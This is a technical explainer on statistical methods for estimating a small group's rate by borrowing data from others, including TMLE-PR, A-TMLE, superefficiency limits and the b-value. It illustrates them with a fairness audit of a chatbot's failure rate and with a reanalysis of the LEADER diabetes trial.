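Without any features, the borrowing bias in the running example is −0.98 × 4, or −3.9 points. Subtracting this bias from the pooled rate of 3.1% brings the estimate back to 7.0%. Whether pooling and then subtracting the bias improves precision depends on the working model for τ(W).

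The simplest model that allows for a difference is a constant gap with no cap on its size (a free intercept). A case's residual, e, is its actual outcome minus the failure rate expected for its group and features. The influence function of the pooled rate weights each residual by Π/p. Least squares estimates the constant gap by weighting each residual by (S − Π)/E[Π × (1 − Π)], and the borrowing-bias formula multiplies the gap by E[Π × (1 − Π)]/p. Correcting for the bias therefore adds (S − Π)e/p to Πe/p, which gives Se/p. The table shows the weights when the group makes up 2% of cases at every value of the features.

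| | Pooled rate, Π/p | Bias correction, (S − Π)/p | Sum, S/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case from the group | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Any other case | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The correction removes exactly what each outsider contributed to the pooled rate. The terms for features and membership combine in the same way, so the full influence function is again (S/p) × (Y − E[Y | S=1]). If the targeting steps solve their equations exactly, the estimate is again 14/200. Adding terms to the bias model, such as a different gap for medical questions, does not change these results as long as the free intercept stays.

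This result assumes that the analyst estimates the pooled rate with an ordinary TMLE, an option van der Laan and colleagues offer, and uses a working model only for the bias. A restrictive model for the pooled rate could lower the variance further, but it could also add its own bias.

van der Laan and colleagues expect a gain in efficiency even when the bias model is only an intercept, which may seem to contradict this. The difference lies in the target. They average the treatment effect over the features of trial patients and outside patients together. Without a bias model, a trial patient of a kind that is rare in the trial must stand in for many similar outside patients, so that patient's residual gets the large weight 1/Π(W). A simple bias model makes such weights unnecessary. A group's failure rate is an average over the group's own cases, each of which counts once, so there are no large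 weights to remove.

### Assuming away the difference

The gain reappears if the analyst drops the intercept and sets the whole bias model to zero. With Π constant at 2%, every residual has a weight of 1, whereas the direct estimate gives 200 residuals a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of zero. If residuals are equally variable in both groups, their contribution to the variance falls by a factor of 50, and their contribution to the standard error by a factor of about seven. Without features, the estimate is the pooled rate, 3.1%, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points.

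Any remaining difference between the group and everyone else biases the pooled estimate, and the interval does not account for that bias. Suppose the group's true failure rate is 4%, one percentage point above everyone else's. The pooled estimate is then about one point too low on average, which is nearly six of its standard errors, so its 95% interval would almost never contain the true rate. The pooled estimate's typical error is still smaller than the direct estimate's at that rate, so an evaluator who wants only the best guess might accept it. An evaluator who has to certify that failures are below a limit, however, cannot use the interval.

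The 50-fold figure also requires good overlap, meaning that many outsiders share the group's features. Suppose half of the group's conversations concern a regional benefits scheme that only 100 outsiders ask about. The group's share is 50% in those conversations and about 1% elsewhere. With equally variable residuals, the residual variance would then fall only about fourfold. If the features identified the group perfectly, Π would be 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, and the pooled estimate would use no outsiders.

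An analyst can also assume that part of the difference is zero. Suppose that everyone asks medical questions 40% of the time, as the group does, and that 11 of the group's 14 failures were on medical questions. A bias model with a term for medical questions but no intercept lets the group's failure rate differ on those questions and assumes that it does not differ on others. The standard error falls only from 1.8 to about 1.6 points, because most failures occur on medical questions, and the group's failure rate on those is still estimated from its 80 medical conversations alone. If the AI also fails more often for the group on other questions, the estimate will be too low.

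Capping the intercept instead of removing it is a compromise, equivalent to ordinary shrinkage. If the cap halves the estimated gap from 4 points to 2, the estimate is 3.1 + 0.98 × 2, or 5.0%, the same as the halfway estimate from crude averaging. The targeting step would then undo the shrinkage, because it corrects exactly the kind of bias that the cap introduces.

For a single rate, the intercept plays the same role as the required arm term in a trial. Keeping it is the right safeguard but removes the whole gain, because the evaluators then have to estimate the group's difference from its own 200 conversations.

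*An Estimator-Robust Design for Augmenting Randomized Controlled Trials with External Real-World Data* (2025) attributes A-TMLE's advantage over an ordinary TMLE to learning the bias model. It suggests that the bias is often small or simple, because researchers who expected a large bias would have been less likely to add the outside data. Auditors can't rely on that reasoning, because they often choose a group because they suspect the AI model performs worse for it.

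### A random sample of outputs graded

Outcomes are missing from an audit when evaluators can't grade everything. Suppose that the 10,000 graded conversations are a random sample from 200,000 that the platform logged. The group then has N = 4,000 logged conversations, of which evaluators graded m = 200. Let G be 1 if they graded a conversation and 0 otherwise. The graded share, m/N, is 5%. The influence function is now

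(S/p) × [Q(1, W) − E[Y | S=1]] + (S/p) × (G/0.05) × [Y − Q(1, W)]

Each graded conversation represents 20 logged ones, so its residual counts 20 times. The first bracket applies to every conversation in the group, graded or not, because the evaluators know the features of each. The predictions no longer cancel within individual conversations, and TMLE-PR can gain precision from them.

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

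variance = (residual variance)/m + (explained variance)/N

The explained variance is how much the predicted failure rates vary from one conversation to another, and the residual variance is what the predictions leave unexplained. With accurate predictions, the two add up to the ordinary variance of a failure, which at a 7% rate is 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.0651. Only graded conversations reveal the residuals, but all 4,000 reveal the predictions. If the predictions explain half the variance, the result is

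0.03255/200 + 0.03255/4,000 = 0.000171

The standard error is 1.31 points, compared with 1.80 for the direct estimate. Without predictions, the evaluators would have to grade about 381 of the group's conversations to get the same precision, about 181 more than they need with predictions. Logging more conversations would add little precision. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would be 1.28 points, because the residual part of the variance depends only on m. If evaluators graded all 4,000 conversations, the two parts would have the same denominator and the method would give the direct estimate.

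Explaining half the variance is hard when failures are rare. Suppose an automatic checker flags 8% of the group's conversations. For its flags to explain half the variance, about 68% of the flagged conversations would have to be failures, compared with 1.7% of the rest. Whether a question is medical explains much less. If the group's failure rate is 13.75% on medical questions and 2.5% on others, that feature explains about 5% of the variance, and the standard error falls from 1.80 to 1.76 percentage points.

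With the checker, the calculation works as follows. Among the group's 4,000 logged conversations, 320 are flagged, so a random sample of 200 should include about 16 of them. By chance the graded sample includes 18, of which 12 are failures, and the other 182 include 2 failures. A pooled regression predicts failure rates of 60% for flagged conversations and 1% for the rest. In the graded sample these predictions add up to 12.6 failures instead of 14, and the targeting step raises them to 65.2% and 1.2%. The analyst then averages the adjusted predictions over all 4,000 conversations:

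0.08 × 65.2% + 0.92 × 1.2% = 6.4%

The direct estimate is 7.0% because the graded sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged conversations than the full log. The targeted estimate uses the full log's share to correct for this.

Graded conversations from outside the group improve the regression's predictions. An analyst with only the group's 14 graded failures would struggle to learn which features go with failure, but the 9,800 graded conversations from outsiders contain another 294 failures. If the regression is wrong about the group, random grading protects the estimate from bias, as random assignment does in a trial.

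A very poor regression can even make the interval wider than the direct estimate's. Prediction-powered inference combines many machine predictions with a few human grades. To avoid widening the interval, *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) multiplies the predictions by a number λ, chosen to minimize the estimated variance. If the predictions are unrelated to the grades, the best λ is zero and the estimator reverts to the direct estimate. One of the paper's methods also borrows from other tasks, which may be other population subgroups, much as TMLE-PR does. It uses labels from those tasks to improve the predictions, then corrects them with the task's own labels.

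Their variance formula looks different because their target is the average over a fixed set of N cases:

variance = (residual variance)/m × (1 − m/N)

This applies if the evaluators want only the failure rate among the 4,000 conversations already logged. The standard error would be 1.24 points, compared with 1.76 for the direct estimate. If they want the rate for future conversations of the same kind, they must also include the uncertainty from having logged these 4,000 and not others. This adds the total variance divided by N, giving the two-part formula above.

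Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use the same principle to audit medical models. They fit a separate prediction model within each group, so each group's estimate uses information from its own unlabeled patients but not from other groups. For a simple average, an intercept in each model serves as the targeting step, because it makes the average predicted outcome match the average observed outcome among the labeled patients. In two audits with real medical data, their method reduced the variance by about half compared with using labeled patients alone. With abundant unlabeled data, the two-part formula gives a reduction of that size when predictions explain about half the variance.

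A missed-case rate needs a little more care, because without a label we can't tell whether a patient belongs in the calculation. Only patients with the condition contribute to the direct estimate's influence function for the share of ill patients that the audited model detects. Gao and Gronsbell replace the condition (1 or 0) in that function with the condition minus its predicted probability. Suppose that 10% of a group have the condition and the audited model detects 80% of them. A missed patient contributes (0 − 0.8)/0.1, or −8, to the direct estimate's influence function. If the prediction model gave that patient a 40% probability of having the condition, the contribution shrinks to 0.6 × (−8), or −4.8. Patients without the condition now contribute too, but only a little if their predicted probabilities are low. The prediction model must also include the audited model's decision as a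 predictor, since otherwise its errors could differ between patients whom the audited model flagged and those whom it did not.

These formulas apply to large samples. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated audits with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smallest group, their intervals contained the true value less often than they should, but no less often than intervals from the labeled data alone. Evaluators who know group membership beforehand can avoid having so few labels by grading a larger random share of a small group's outputs. Gao and Gronsbell note that their method remains valid if evaluators fix the number of labels for each group and choose cases at random within each group.

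### Users randomized between two versions

If a platform randomizes its users between an old and a new version of a chatbot, the trial method applies unchanged. In the earlier example, with failure rates of 9% and 5%, adjusting for one weak feature reduced the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Better features would reduce it more, within the limits that apply to any valid interval. If users have several conversations each, the analyst should sum the influence-function values for each user before calculating the standard error, because one person's conversations tend to succeed or fail together.

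Evaluators can also use such an experiment to estimate the group's failure rate under the new version alone. The problem is the same as with random grading, except that conversations are randomly assigned to the new version instead of to grading. The group has 200 conversations, and the outcome under the new version is known for 100 of them. At a failure rate of 5%, the direct estimate from those 100 has a standard error of 2.2 points. Predictions that explained half the variance would reduce it to 1.9 points. The gain is smaller than in the grading example because the outcome is already known for half the conversations, rather than one in 20.

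If the evaluators instead run both versions on the same prompts, they observe two outcomes for each prompt and can subtract the old version's from the new version's. The difference is 1 if only the new version fails, −1 if only the old one fails and 0 if both fail or both succeed. The target is the plain average of these differences over the group's prompts. Because no outcomes are missing, the targeting step returns the observed average whatever the regression predicts, as in any fully graded audit.

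Running both versions on the same prompts is still a better way to gain precision than borrowing in this example. Suppose that, of 200 prompts from the group, only the old version fails on 12, only the new version fails on 4, and both fail on 6. The failure rates are again 9% and 5%, a difference of −4 points. But the standard error is 2.0 points instead of the 3.6 in the randomized experiment, and the 95% interval runs from −7.9 to −0.1 points.

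Part of this gain comes from grading 400 outputs instead of 200. A randomized experiment with 400 conversations from the group would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the rest comes from comparing the versions on identical prompts. The evaluators need no data from outside the group, but they need prompts they can replay. Replaying them is easy for single questions but much harder for long conversations, where a user's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply.

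The table compares the four designs, using the numbers from the examples.

| Design | Outcomes missing for the group | Result | Standard error in points, direct estimate → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output graded, TMLE-PR | None | The direct estimate, 7.0% | 1.80 → 1.80 |
| Every output graded, A-TMLE | None | With a free intercept, the direct estimate, 7.0%; with the bias model set to zero and no features, the pooled rate, 3.1% | 1.80 → 1.80 with the intercept; 1.80 → 0.17 without it, but with a bias of −3.9 points if the true rates are 7% and 3% |
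| 200 of 4,000 outputs graded at random | Failure or success in 3,800 ungraded conversations | A rate that also uses predictions for ungraded conversations | 1.80 → 1.31 if predictions explain half the variance |
| Users randomized between two versions | Each conversation's outcome under the other version | A difference between versions, as in a trial | 3.6 → 3.5 with one weak feature |

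## How much narrower a valid interval can become

In a fully graded audit, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points if the evaluators let the group's failure rate differ from everyone else's, and about 0.2 if they assume the rates are the same. An obvious compromise is to allow for a difference only if the sample shows one, and otherwise report the shorter interval.

### Letting the data decide

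The simplest way to do this is test-then-pool, which uses a significance test to choose between the direct and the pooled estimate, each with its own interval. The table shows the results for several true differences, treating both estimates as normally distributed. The bias of the pooled estimate is within 2% of the true difference.

| True difference (points) | Typical error, direct | Typical error, pooled | Coverage of pooled 95% interval | Coverage of test-then-pool |
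|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0% | 57% |

The pooled estimate has the lower mean squared error when the true difference is below about 1.8 points. But at a difference of 1 point, its interval contains the true rate in only about one sample in a thousand.

Testing for a difference first hardly improves coverage, because the test detects a 1-point difference in only 9% of samples. In most of those samples the direct estimate is unusually high, so the direct interval often excludes the true rate too. Coverage recovers only when the difference is large enough for the test to detect reliably.

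### Superefficiency

Test-then-pool is crude, and A-TMLE chooses its working models more carefully. *Adaptive debiased machine learning using data-driven model selection techniques* (van der Laan, Carone and colleagues, 2026) presents the general theory behind A-TMLE. It covers estimators that choose a simple model from the data and then remove bias as if that model had been chosen in advance.

An estimator is regular if its errors keep the same large-sample distribution when the truth changes by too little for the sample to detect reliably. The efficiency bound is the lowest variance a regular estimator can have. A superefficient estimator has a variance below this bound at some possible truths, and it cannot be regular there.

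van der Laan and colleagues show how model selection produces superefficiency. As the sample grows, the selected model approaches a fixed one, which they call the oracle model. If the truth lies within the oracle model, the estimator's variance is the one that applies to the simpler model. Having to learn the model from the data costs nothing in large samples, because the resulting error is a product of two approximation errors and vanishes faster than the standard error does.

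In the running example, consider a procedure that drops the group's difference from the model when there is little evidence for it. If the true difference is exactly zero, the procedure will eventually have the pooled estimate's standard error of 0.2 where the efficiency bound is 1.8. (A-TMLE's compulsory arm term rules out this particular shortcut for treatment effects, so its gains have to come from other simplifications.)

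The trouble starts just outside the oracle model. Let σ² be the efficiency bound without the simplification and σ₀² the variance with it, both for a sample of the size at hand. Let h be the size of the departure from the oracle model, on a scale that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as standard errors do. When the procedure measures fit by likelihood, the mean squared error under the worst departure of size h is

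h² × (σ² − σ₀²) + σ₀²

With σ = 1.8 and σ₀ = 0.2, this is 3.20h² + 0.04. It is below the direct estimate's 3.24 when h is less than 1 and equal to it when h is 1, a bias of 1.8 points. A 5% significance test designed to detect a bias of that size would do so only 17% of the time.

More data do not solve this problem. Four times as many conversations would halve both standard errors, but departures half as large would then be enough to make the interval invalid, and they would be just as hard to detect.

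Coverage falls further the more precision the estimator gained. At h = 1, the bias divided by the reported standard error is √(σ²/σ₀² − 1). An estimator that cut the variance by a fifth would have a bias of half a standard error, and its 95% intervals would cover 92% of the time. If it cut the variance in half, coverage would be 83%. The pooled estimate cuts the variance by a factor of 81, and its coverage is practically zero.

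Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the short interval is valid for the oracle parameter, which is the target calculated after replacing the truth with its best approximation in the simple model. If that model has no features and no difference between groups, the oracle parameter is the failure rate over all 10,000 conversations. An evaluator who reports the interval as one for the group's own failure rate is therefore mislabeling it.

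### The limit on valid intervals

Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) show in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* that no procedure can escape this trade-off. They study combining a small randomized trial, which gives an unbiased estimate, with a large set of observational records, which may give a biased one.

The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose everyone else's failure rate is 3%, which 9,800 conversations establish almost exactly. The group's rate could be 3% or 4%. Everyone else's data would look the same in both cases, so only the group's 200 conversations can distinguish them, and the 1-point difference is little more than half the standard error of an estimate from those 200.

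If the small group's true failure rate is 4%, a valid interval must contain 4% in at least 95% of samples. The limit on the power of a test then implies that, if the true rate is 3%, the interval can exclude 4% in at most 14% of samples. The pooled interval, at roughly 2.6% to 3.4%, would exclude 4% almost every time, so an interval that short when the groups are alike cannot also be valid when they differ slightly.

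Chen and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let u be the standard error of the unbiased estimate, v that of the possibly biased one, and B the largest bias that the analyst can't rule out beforehand. Any interval that is valid for every bias up to B has

expected length ≥ c × [uv/√(u² + v²) + min(u, B)]

where c is a fixed positive number. The first term in the brackets is the standard error of the best weighted average of the two estimates when neither is biased. The second is the price of possible bias. The actual bias appears nowhere in the formula, so the bound is the same even if the actual bias is zero. Without prior knowledge that B is well below u, the expected length is at least c × u, and the ordinary interval is already a fixed multiple of u. Borrowing can therefore improve on it by at most a constant factor, however many outsiders there are.

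If the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, and we place no limit on the bias, we can calculate that factor by adding up the power limits over every possible value of the group's rate. The expected length of a valid 95% interval is at least 3.33u, compared with 3.92u for the ordinary interval. In the example, these lengths are 6.0 and 7.1 points, so a valid interval can be at most 15% shorter on average.

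A simple interval achieves this reduction in width when the groups are alike. It extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the direct estimate, instead of 1.96, and is stretched if necessary to include everyone else's rate. It can then miss the true rate in only one direction, so it covers that rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the difference between the groups. With the group at 7.0% and everyone else at 3.0%, it runs from 3.0% to 10.0%, which is practically the same width as the ordinary interval of 3.5% to 10.5%.

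### What prior knowledge would buy

The bound allows a much narrower interval if the evaluators know that the difference is small. Chen and colleagues construct an interval for this case by widening the usual pooled interval by B on each side. If the evaluators knew that the group's failure rate was within half a point of everyone else's, this interval would extend 0.9 points either way, compared with 3.5 for the direct interval. The widened interval stays shorter than the direct one until B reaches about 3.1 points.

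B has to come from outside the sample, since the sample can't rule out a difference of 1 point. Evaluators with many groups could try to learn from the other groups how large such differences usually are. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2026) develops a method of this kind for combining treatment effects from many patient strata. Its standard confidence interval for the overall effect requires all the strata to have the same effect. When effects differ, the method gives a prediction interval for the effect in a new stratum that resembles the others. This interval is right for most strata, but not necessarily for the one group under audit.

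### Estimation is easier, but only somewhat

The limits are less strict for an analyst who needs only a good estimate, not an interval. Chen and colleagues propose an estimator that starts from the direct estimate and moves it towards the more precise one, but never by more than a set number of standard errors. With the setting in their data example, the running example's estimate would fall from 7.0% to about 4.9%.

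The simulations used about 250 trial patients and 10,000 observational records, close to the sizes in the running example. With no bias in the records, the new estimator's mean squared error was about an eighth of the trial-only estimator's. With severe bias, it was 2.3 times the trial-only estimator's. Simply using the observational records in that case gave an error 21 times as large as the trial-only estimator's, so the cap on movement limits the error from biased records.

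Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, prove a limit on such gains. Suppose an estimator's mean squared error stays below a fixed multiple of 1/N for every bias in a given range, where N is the number of trial patients. Its worst-case error is then at least some smaller multiple of 1/N, even when the observational data have no bias. For a group with 200 cases, the worst-case error would be at least that smaller multiple of 1/200, even with millions of outside conversations.

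This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result that their estimator performs nearly as well as one designed using a known limit on the bias. Their guarantee lets the error grow by a factor that increases slowly with the sample size, which Yang and colleagues' condition forbids. Both results allow gains as large as those in the simulations, but an analyst has to accept a larger error when the groups differ in return for a smaller one when they don't.

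### From trials to demographic groups

In both papers, the unbiased data come from a randomized trial and the larger dataset comes from ordinary records. For AI failure rates, the group's own cases take the place of the trial. These cases are unbiased because they are a random sample of the group's interactions, and either all of them or a random selection are graded. Estimating a single failure rate involves no treatment assignment, so it doesn't need both papers' assumptions about treatment probabilities.

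Cases from people outside the small group take the place of the observational records. In a medical study, the bias comes from unmeasured differences between patients who did and didn't get the treatment. Here, the bias is the difference between the group's failure rate and everyone else's, including any difference that arises because they ask different questions. The proofs treat the bias as an unknown number and don't depend on its cause.

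Chen and colleagues mostly assume that the observational records represent the population of interest. That assumption would be wrong here because the target is the small group. They note that their theory also extends to populations that the trial represents. That version fits an audit better and is simpler, since the analyst doesn't have to generalize the group's results to anyone else.

The assumption most likely to fail is that both estimates are approximately normal. It is tolerable with 14 failures in 200 conversations, but not with only six conversations, where figures such as the 15% saving would be unreliable. The lower bounds also assume normally distributed outcomes, but each conversation either fails or doesn't. Having yes-or-no outcomes changes the exact constants in small samples, but it gives the evaluators no new information about the difference between the groups.

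The limits don't affect the gain from predicting ungraded outputs, which makes u itself smaller and does not depend on the groups being alike.

### How rare are the bad cases?

Defenders of adaptive estimators reply that a minimax result describes the worst case, which may be rare. In simulations built to resemble real trials, coverage often stays close to 95%. This is plausible for superefficient estimators with modest gains in precision, since even at h = 1, reducing the variance by a fifth lowers coverage by only about three percentage points.

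van der Laan and colleagues add that analysts often assume a simple model anyway. A procedure that starts from that model and adds terms when the data call for them has a worst-case bias no larger than the fixed model's, at least for small departures. They also argue that giving up some regularity can be worthwhile when regular estimators perform very badly, for example when some kinds of patient almost never get one of the treatments. The first argument applies to audits. The second mostly doesn't, because the direct estimate of a group's failure rate is always available and needs no outsiders with similar features.

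Yang and colleagues' method chooses the weight on the observational data by cross-validation, checking each candidate weight against held-out trial data. When they tested how often the method goes wrong, using 50 trial patients and an extreme bias, it gave the observational data more than a tenth of the weight in only a handful of 5,000 runs. They call this a high-probability safeguard. But an extreme bias is the easiest kind to detect, and the harmful differences in the running example are around 1 or 2 points.

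In their more realistic test, the combined estimate had a larger typical error than the experiment alone in five of six settings. They generated artificial data resembling a well-known job-training experiment with 185 trainees and 260 controls, then added controls modelled on two national surveys. In the worst setting, the typical error was $768 with the added controls and $646 without them. In the one setting that improved, it was $617 with them and $647 without.

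Whether bad cases are rare in AI audits depends on how much failure rates usually differ between groups. If the differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the fully pooled interval would contain the true rate for only 30% of groups. Covering even 90% of groups would require a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, which is unlikely for groups that auditors chose because they suspected a disparity.

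### The b-value

An analyst who borrows anyway can report how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, propose calculating a series of intervals, one for each possible limit on the bias. The limit, b, is the largest bias allowed divided by the standard error of the unbiased estimate. The interval widens as b increases, and the b-value is the b at which the interval first includes the value the analyst hoped to rule out.

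The method requires two independent estimates, but the pooled rate includes the group's own cases. Lin and colleagues give a formula that removes the overlap, and for a failure rate the result is exactly the rate among everyone else. In the running example, the inputs are therefore 7.0% for the group, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and 3.0% for everyone else, with a standard error of 0.2.

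They compare three ways of combining the estimates and recommend soft-thresholding, which caps how far the unbiased estimate can move, much as Chen and colleagues do. Unlike a plain weighted average, soft-thresholding has bounded error however large the bias is. Its coverage also falls steadily as the bias grows, so the analyst only has to check coverage at the largest bias allowed. This check isn't enough for test-then-pool, because its coverage in the table above is lowest at a bias of about 1 point and then recovers.

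Suppose the company wants to show that the group's failure rate is below 5%. With Lin and colleagues' default cap of 1.96 standard errors, the combined estimate is 3.5%. The b-value is about 0.66, or 1.2 percentage points, so the company can conclude that the group's rate is below 5% only if it assumes that this rate is within that distance of everyone else's. A plain weighted average would raise the allowed difference to 1.6 points.

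This assumption is very close to the conclusion. The failure rate for everyone else is 3%, with little uncertainty, so a rate below 5% for the group means a difference of less than 2 percentage points. To show this, the company has to assume that the difference is at most 1.2 points, even though it is 4 points in its own sample.

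## Simulations and the LEADER trial

In a simulation, analysts know the true effect in a subgroup, so they can measure coverage directly. Qiu and colleagues simulated trials that resemble LEADER, in which 9,340 people with type 2 diabetes took either the drug liraglutide or a placebo. They then applied A-TMLE to LEADER itself, where nobody knows the true subgroup effects.

### A simulated trial of 2,000 people

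Each simulated trial had 2,000 patients with 11 features, such as age, body mass index (BMI) and kidney function, which roughly matched LEADER's published summary statistics. The subgroup represented LEADER's Asian patients and was leaner on average. It had about 197 patients, or 10% of the trial, which is close to the 200 conversations in the running example. Half the patients got the drug. The outcome was a major cardiac event within 3.8 years, and about 14% of patients had one.

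Qiu and colleagues generated the events in three ways, all using the hazard, which is the rate of events at a given moment among patients who have not yet had one. In scenario 1, the drug reduces the hazard by 45% in the subgroup and by 5% among everyone else. In scenario 2, the effects are the same, but the hazard depends on the features in more complicated ways. In scenario 3, the reduction grows after 18 months, from 30% to 55% in the subgroup and from 2% to 10% among everyone else.

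These settings are deliberately hard on methods that borrow data from outside the subgroup. In scenario 1, the drug's effect is about −6 percentage points in the subgroup and between −1 and 0 elsewhere, based on a rough calculation from the published settings. A simple pooled comparison would miss most of the subgroup's benefit, because borrowing would bias the estimate by 4 to 5 points.

The simulations compared five estimators. Three use only the subgroup's data: the unadjusted difference between arms, an ordinary TMLE, and augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), which adds the correction for residuals directly to the estimate instead of adjusting the predictions. The other two are TMLE-PR and A-TMLE. The table gives the mean squared error (×10⁻²) over 500 repetitions, with the coverage of the 95% intervals in brackets.

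| | Unadjusted | AIPW | Subgroup-only TMLE | TMLE-PR | A-TMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.211 (94%) | 0.167 (96%) | 0.165 (96%) | 0.127 (98%) | 0.141 (95%) |
| Scenario 2 | 0.172 (96%) | 0.160 (97%) | 0.157 (97%) | 0.117 (99%) | 0.124 (96%) |
| Scenario 3 | 0.170 (95%) | 0.162 (97%) | 0.165 (95%) | 0.114 (98%) | 0.119 (97%) |

In scenario 1, the subgroup-only TMLE has a mean squared error of 0.165 × 10⁻², which corresponds to a typical error of 4.1 percentage points. The typical error is 3.6 points for TMLE-PR and 3.8 for A-TMLE. TMLE-PR's mean squared error is 23% lower than the subgroup-only TMLE's, about the same reduction as from adding 30% more subgroup patients. A-TMLE's is 15% lower, equivalent to adding 17% more. Both do somewhat better in the other two scenarios.

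With 500 repetitions, chance can easily shift a mean squared error by 6% and coverage by a percentage point. The advantage over the subgroup-only methods is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

A rough calculation suggests that test-then-pool would usually pool here and get the wrong answer. The subgroup's effect differs from everyone else's by 5 to 6 points, little more than one standard error of the subgroup's own estimate, so a 5% significance test would detect the difference in only about a quarter of samples. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues, who argue that test-then-pool would gain nothing because the bias is large relative to the standard error and the test would usually reject pooling. It also makes A-TMLE's coverage of 95% to 97% a better result than the paper's description implies.

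### Intervals that are too wide

TMLE-PR's intervals contained the true effect in 98% or 99% of samples, which is safe but means they are wider than they need to be. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the reported standard errors with the actual spread of the estimates over the 500 repetitions, coverage fell to 96%. The intervals are therefore too wide because the reported standard errors are too large.

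TMLE-PR's intervals are too wide, which cancels most of its benefit for anyone who relies on them. If the estimates are roughly normal, 98% coverage implies that the reported standard error is about 1.2 times the true one, or about 4.2 points instead of 3.5 in scenario 1. The same calculation for the subgroup-only TMLE gives about 4.3 points. TMLE-PR's estimates are closer to the truth, but its reported intervals are hardly any narrower. A-TMLE's intervals are about 12% narrower in scenario 1.

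Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may happen because they estimated each patient's probability of being assigned the drug, even though they knew it was one half. Estimating a known probability can make an estimator more precise when the outcome regression is wrong, because it corrects for chance imbalances between the arms. The usual standard error formula does not account for this gain in precision.

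A pooled regression could easily be wrong here, since the drug's much larger benefit in the subgroup must be estimated from data mostly on patients outside it. But Qiu and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility. Repeating the simulation with the probability fixed at one half would test it.

TMLE-PR also had a small bias of 0.4 to 0.5 points in every scenario, about three times what chance would typically produce, but this bias added almost nothing to the mean squared error. A-TMLE's bias was below 0.1 points throughout.

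### When features reveal who is in the subgroup

A second set of simulations removed the large difference in the drug's effect and made subgroup membership much easier to predict from BMI, age, kidney function and other features. This changed the ranking of the estimators. In scenario 1, the mean squared error (×10⁻²) was 0.198 for the subgroup-only TMLE, 0.151 for TMLE-PR and 0.102 for A-TMLE. Compared with the subgroup-only TMLE, TMLE-PR reduced the error by 24%, about the same as before, but A-TMLE's reduction rose to 48%, equivalent to having almost twice as many patients in the subgroup. A-TMLE's coverage stayed close to 95%.

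A short calculation suggests where the extra gain comes from. Suppose A-TMLE describes the pooled effect with a single constant and the borrowing bias with a constant and an arm term. If residuals are equally variable everywhere, its variance relative to a subgroup-only estimate is roughly

(everyone else's average share among patients with the subgroup's features) + (the subgroup's share of the trial)

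If the features don't predict membership, the sum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and A-TMLE doesn't reduce the variance. If they identify most members, so that everyone else's average share is only 0.4, the sum is 0.5 and the variance halves.

The gain thus depends on patients who have few counterparts outside the subgroup. For them, the formula for the borrowing bias gives a correction close to zero, and the constant effect comes mostly from other kinds of patients. This did no harm in the second set of simulations because the drug worked about equally well for everyone. In the first set, the drug's effect differed greatly, but membership was harder to predict. Neither set combined a large difference in effect with easily predicted membership, which is where this shortcut would be most dangerous. In their discussion, Qiu and colleagues warn that A-TMLE may leave bias uncorrected in such regions.

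### The LEADER reanalysis

LEADER included 936 Asian and 777 Black patients. The original analysis found no significant differences in liraglutide's effect by race, but the trial was too small to test for them reliably. Qiu and colleagues estimated the drug's effect on the risk of a major cardiac event in each group at three time points. The table gives the A-TMLE estimates in percentage points.

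| | 365 days | 540 days | 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Black patients | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.1 |

All six 95% intervals exclude zero. The paper compares these results with those from subgroup-only AIPW, whose intervals are much wider and include zero, but reports no results for TMLE-PR. For Asian patients, the AIPW estimate itself is close to zero, so the two methods give quite different impressions of whether the drug helps these patients.

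The results are statistically compatible. If Asian patients had events at the trial's average rate, about 7.6% would have had one within two years. A simple comparison of 468 treated and 468 untreated patients would then have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval would extend more than 3 points either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero is therefore consistent with a true reduction of 1.5 points, no effect or moderate harm.

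The A-TMLE interval is far narrower. For the interval around an estimate of −1.5 to exclude zero, the standard error must be below 0.77 points, less than half that of the simple comparison. The variance is then less than a fifth as large, a bigger reduction than in the simulations.

Such a gain depends heavily on the working models. The estimated borrowing bias in LEADER was small, so the A-TMLE estimate for Asian patients is close to the pooled effect, adjusted to their features. If the drug did nothing for these 936 patients, the pooled effect would be wrong by about 1.5 points. That error is less than one standard error of the subgroup's own estimate, so their data cannot reliably distinguish the same benefit as everyone else from no benefit. The formula for the worst small departure from an adaptive estimator's simple model implies that an interval based on an estimate with a fifth of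 the variance could contain the true effect in only about half of samples.

The disagreement therefore can't show which method came closer to the truth. The subgroup result may have been low by chance and A-TMLE right to correct it, or liraglutide may help Asian patients less than others and the A-TMLE estimate may miss that difference. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of similar drugs that found a stronger effect in Asian patients, which favours the first explanation, but it included LEADER and so is not fully independent evidence. They also cite a study of a related drug that found no clear differences by race in short-term blood sugar, blood pressure or cholesterol.

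Agreement between the estimates at the three times adds little evidence, because an event in the first year counts in all three. It is a little odd that the estimated benefit does not grow between one and two years, since at the trial's average pace about twice as many patients have had an event by two years as by one. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the drug prevented events in the first year and had no net effect in the second. Estimates for the whole trial at the same three times would show whether this pattern comes from the pooled effect or from the correction.

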